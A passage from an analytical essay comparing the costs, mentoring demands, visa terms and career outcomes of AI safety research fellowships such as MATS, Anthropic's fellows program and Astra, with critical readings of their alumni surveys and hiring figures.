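| Anthropic's 2026 rates, 6 months | $100,100 | $90,000 | $190,100 | |
| Astra, 5 months | $42,000 | $75,000 | $117,000 | Daily meals |
| MATS summer 2026, 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 | Housing, meals, travel |
| MATS autumn 2026, 10 weeks | $11,500 | $18,500 | $30,000 | Housing, meals, travel |
| MATS winter 2027, 12 weeks, technical | $17,700 | Up to $44,300 | Up to $62,000 | Housing, meals, travel |
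| MATS extension, 6 months (autumn 2026 terms) | $46,100 | $48,000 | $94,100 | |

Compute budgets have changed far more than program lengths. In winter 2027, MATS will give technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for compute, so a technical fellow could cost more than twice as much as a summer 2026 fellow for the same twelve weeks.

During the extension, MATS pays fellows $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 for compute. The stipend is about 50% more than the $5,000 a month it set for the autumn main phase, probably because extension fellows pay their own rent. The autumn main phase and a six-month extension together cost about $124,000 per fellow, plus housing, meals and travel. Anthropic spends about the same on each fellow over four months.

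These sums leave out staff, offices and the mentors' own salaries, and may also leave out some research expenses. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended grants of $2,321,550 for research projects in MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort.

### When six months pay for themselves

For an organizer who wants only papers, the cost of a paper is the cost of a fellow divided by the number of papers per fellow. At the same weekly cost per fellow, six months cost 2.6 times as much as ten weeks (26 weeks versus 10), so six-month fellows would have to produce 2.6 times as many papers each for the cost per paper to be equal.

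If 25% of ten-week fellows and 60% of six-month fellows produced a paper, both invented rates, a paper would cost about $292,000 from the short program and $317,000 from the long one. If the six-month rate were 70%, the long program's cost would fall to about $272,000 per paper, making it the cheaper one. The publication rates that Anthropic and MATS report are far too imprecise to settle a comparison that a ten-point change can reverse.

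If more than about 38% of ten-week fellows produced a paper, a six-month program could not break even unless some of its fellows wrote more than one.

The calculation probably understates the relative cost of the short program in two ways. Ten-week fellows often finish their papers later, on extension money, on a grant or in their own time. Organizers also spend money on finding, admitting and setting up each fellow, regardless of the length of the stay. If that came to $20,000 per fellow (another invented figure), six months would cost only 2.3 times as much as ten weeks.

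Counting papers also ignores their quality. One careful paper may be worth more than three thin ones, and the extra months mostly go into controls and writing. The calculation leaves out the value of training and of finding people to hire as well. A company that hires a third of its fellows may get more from those hires than from all the papers.

An organizer with a fixed budget can also admit more people by paying them less. MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 for winter 2023–24, which made room for about 18 more fellows in a cohort of 63. Surveyed alumni had said they would have come for an average of $2,160 a month, less than half the new rate. But MATS acknowledged that the survey left out people who had not joined because they found the old stipend too low.

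### Mentors' hours

An organizer who can pay for another six-month fellow still needs someone to supervise them. In winter 2023–24, MATS fellows had a median of two hours a week of contact with their mentor and an average of three. At two hours a week, a fellow takes up 20 hours of a mentor's time in ten weeks and 52 in six months. When MATS asked its mentors about taking on one more fellow, 95% said it would slow down their own projects.

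A mentor with four spare hours a week can supervise two fellows at a time. Over a year, that is six fellows in three short cohorts or four in two six-month cohorts. Short cohorts save less mentor time at MATS, because most fellows stay on. If three cohorts of 100 start each year and 80% of the fellows continue for another six months, about 65 people are in the main phase at any time and about 120 are in the extension. Extension fellows see less of their mentors, but there are nearly twice as many of them as main-phase fellows.

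An hour of mentoring probably also achieves more with a fellow in their fifth month than with a newcomer, who still needs the background explained. A program short of mentors therefore has some reason to keep the fellows it has already trained. MATS went further in August 2026 by launching a Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year. It is open only to experienced researchers who can work with a high degree of independence.

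The shortage of mentors also affects hiring after a fellowship. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their organizations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they mostly hired people who needed little supervision. They valued a reference from a trusted researcher who had worked with the candidate above any other evidence, including publications.

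The interviewees disagreed about how long it takes to earn such a reference. Some said that three-month projects are often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many people. Both can be right, depending on the job. A month may show whether someone fits a particular team that will keep supervising them, but a candidate for an unsupervised job has to show that they can choose their own next step, which takes longer to observe.

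### Desks, cohorts and visas

A desk can serve two six-month fellows a year or three four-month ones. MATS's move to three cohorts a year also lets each desk serve three main-phase fellows, though the main phases fill only 34 weeks of the year. Remote work reduces the need for desks. Anthropic has desks in Berkeley and London but accepts remote fellows in the United States, Britain and Canada. During MATS's 2024 extension, almost half the fellows worked remotely, mainly for visa and personal reasons.

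More cohorts a year also help applicants. Someone who misses a deadline or narrowly fails to get in waits about four months for the next start instead of six. But the organizer has to run admissions three times a year instead of twice, and MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026.

Whether a program helps with visas now matters more than how long it lasts, although visa rules once favored short stays in the United States. About half of MATS's fellows come from abroad, and MATS supports J-1 visa applications. Constellation gives Astra fellows guidance on visas. In its advertisement for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that it could not sponsor visas for fellows and that they must already have the right to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada. This requirement excludes many foreign applicants, whatever the length of the fellowship. It also means that Anthropic's fellows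 can more easily take a local job afterwards, which probably raises their hiring rate.

### What a fellow gives up

Almost half of MATS's winter 2023–24 fellows were students. A twelve-week summer program can fit mostly into a university vacation, while a six-month program takes up at least one term. Even a short absence can cause problems. One graduate told MATS that leaving to do unrelated work had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor, and another thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job.

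How much income a fellow loses depends more on the program than on its length. Anthropic's stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, so many engineers would lose little or no pay. MATS's winter 2027 stipend is equivalent to about $77,000 a year. A hypothetical engineer who earns $150,000 a year would give up about $35,000 in pay over twelve weeks and receive a stipend of about $18,000, plus housing and meals.

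Job security is harder to replace, because an employer may agree to three months of unpaid leave but is much less likely to hold a job open for six, and neither Anthropic nor MATS promises fellows a job afterward. Some fellows still had no job or funding five months after the 2024 extension. One track of the MATS Residency is partly for alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier lab, so MATS evidently expects some graduates to need more time.

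### Where fellows go afterwards

All the programs report that many of their fellows go on to work in AI safety, but they count different things.

| Source | People covered | Length | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for the 2026 cohorts | "Previous cohorts" | Mostly 6 months | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | "Past cohorts" | 4 to 6 months, or 2 plus up to 4 | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |
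| Constellation | Astra's first cohort, about 20 places | 12 weeks | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | Mostly 8 weeks, plus an extension for some | 78% work on alignment |
| MATS, for autumn 2026 | Alumni from before 2025 | 8 to 10 weeks, plus an extension for many | 80% work in AI safety or security |
| MATS, for winter 2027 | Alumni from before 2026 | Same | 75% work in AI safety or security |

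Anthropic's two figures don't show that hiring fell as the program got shorter, because the earlier one counts offers and the later one counts people who joined. Some fellows presumably turned their offers down. The 40% is also likely to be based on very few people. Applications for the 2026 cohorts closed on 12 January, when the six-month pilot had finished but the October 2025 cohort was only halfway through its full term. If the figure mainly describes the pilot, which was planned for 10 to 15 people, it could mean as few as five offers.

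Anthropic's rate also depends on how many people Anthropic wants to hire. Its fellows work for months with researchers who can recommend them for a job, and the company has been growing fast. MATS has few research jobs of its own, so its fellows have to persuade another organization to hire them, and those in the 2024 extension had little success with frontier labs. This difference in hiring could arise even if both programs lasted equally long and trained people equally well.

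Astra's figure appears in the advertising for a five-month program, but it comes from the first cohort, whose program was much shorter. In its original announcement, Constellation scheduled that cohort for 8 January to 1 April 2024, with around 20 places, so one person would change the result by about five percentage points. If anything, the figure is evidence that twelve weeks can be enough, although Constellation doesn't say how many of these fellows would have found such jobs anyway.

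### What MATS's surveys can show

MATS's 2024 survey covered its first four programs, which ended in summer 2023. Of the 72 alumni who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together, the two groups make up 78%, but independent research can mean anything from a well-funded project to research done while living on savings and looking for a job.

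The response rate leaves the true share of recipients working on alignment uncertain. About 157 people must have received the survey, and about 56 of them reported working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents did and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

MATS's later percentages are 80% and 75%, and the second also covers everyone who graduated in 2025. Recent graduates have had less time to find work, so the lower figure need not mean that the program has become less effective or that jobs are scarcer.

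MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and analyzed 106 responses. The results come closer than any of the other figures to a comparison of lengths, because they separate alumni who left after the main phase from those who took the extension. For the three cohorts from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25, the percentages work out as follows:

| | Main phase only (27 people) | With extension (36 people) |
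|---|---|---|
| Any publication after MATS | 74% | 81% |
| Paper at a top conference | 41% | 42% |

The gap is surprisingly small for four or more extra months. But the latest of these extensions had finished only recently, if at all, so some of its papers were still to come. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond to the survey. This could hide a real difference, because fellows who left after ten weeks and published nothing had little reason to respond.

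The same survey isn't useful for comparing jobs. It lists all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension as working at a frontier lab and 94% of them as working at an AI safety organization. The two figures can't both refer to respondents' main employers, and they are hard to reconcile with MATS's own summary, in which 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at a safety organization.

Respondents most often credited MATS with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their résumés (30), giving them professional connections (24) and getting them a reference from their mentor (21). A fellow can list a selective program on a résumé after ten weeks as easily as after six months, but extra time is more likely to improve their skills and their mentor's reference.

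### Six hundred fellows on LinkedIn

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. It estimates that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, which matches MATS's own figure, but describes the result as directional rather than conclusive.

When a commenter on the post asked how Clay had defined working in AI safety, Clay replied that there was no formal definition and that it was a matter of "eyeballing it a bit". Two commenters were surprised that the share was so high. The sample may overstate it, because it includes only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field may not list it. The sample also includes some current participants, who would raise the share if Clay counted them.

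Another commenter asked how many alumni worked at frontier labs, and in which roles. Clay estimated that about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, worked at these labs outside the safety teams. Some of them could count as doing safety work, but only under a broad definition.

Clay's count of repeat fellowships is more reliable because it doesn't require judging what counts as safety work. About 11% of the people in the dataset did another fellowship afterwards, which Clay thought inefficient. One commenter disagreed, arguing that changing careers takes some people about three months and others about six, so a second fellowship may give them the time they need. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 17.3% for Apart, even though Apart's fellowship lasts longer than MATS's main phase. But Apart recruits through its open weekend sprints, so its fellows may start with less experience.

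### Who would have entered the field anyway

At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its fellows what they would most likely have done without it. Of those fellows, 24% said they would have done alignment research on their own, and 13% said they would have done it with another mentor. Such people would have counted as working on alignment in the 2024 survey even if they had never attended MATS. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and MATS could have changed their careers more.

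Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, says that many of the applicants it rejects are also very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. Their later careers would make a useful comparison with those of MATS fellows. If most of the rejected applicants also ended up in the field, the 75% rate for MATS fellows would reflect the quality of its applicants more than the effect of its training.

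Kidd has also set out the case for a randomized trial, in which MATS would choose among applicants at random and compare the results 6 to 18 months later to measure the effect of attending. To measure the effect of length, an organizer would have to randomly assign equally promising fellows to ten weeks or six months, and some would have to leave just as their research was gaining momentum.
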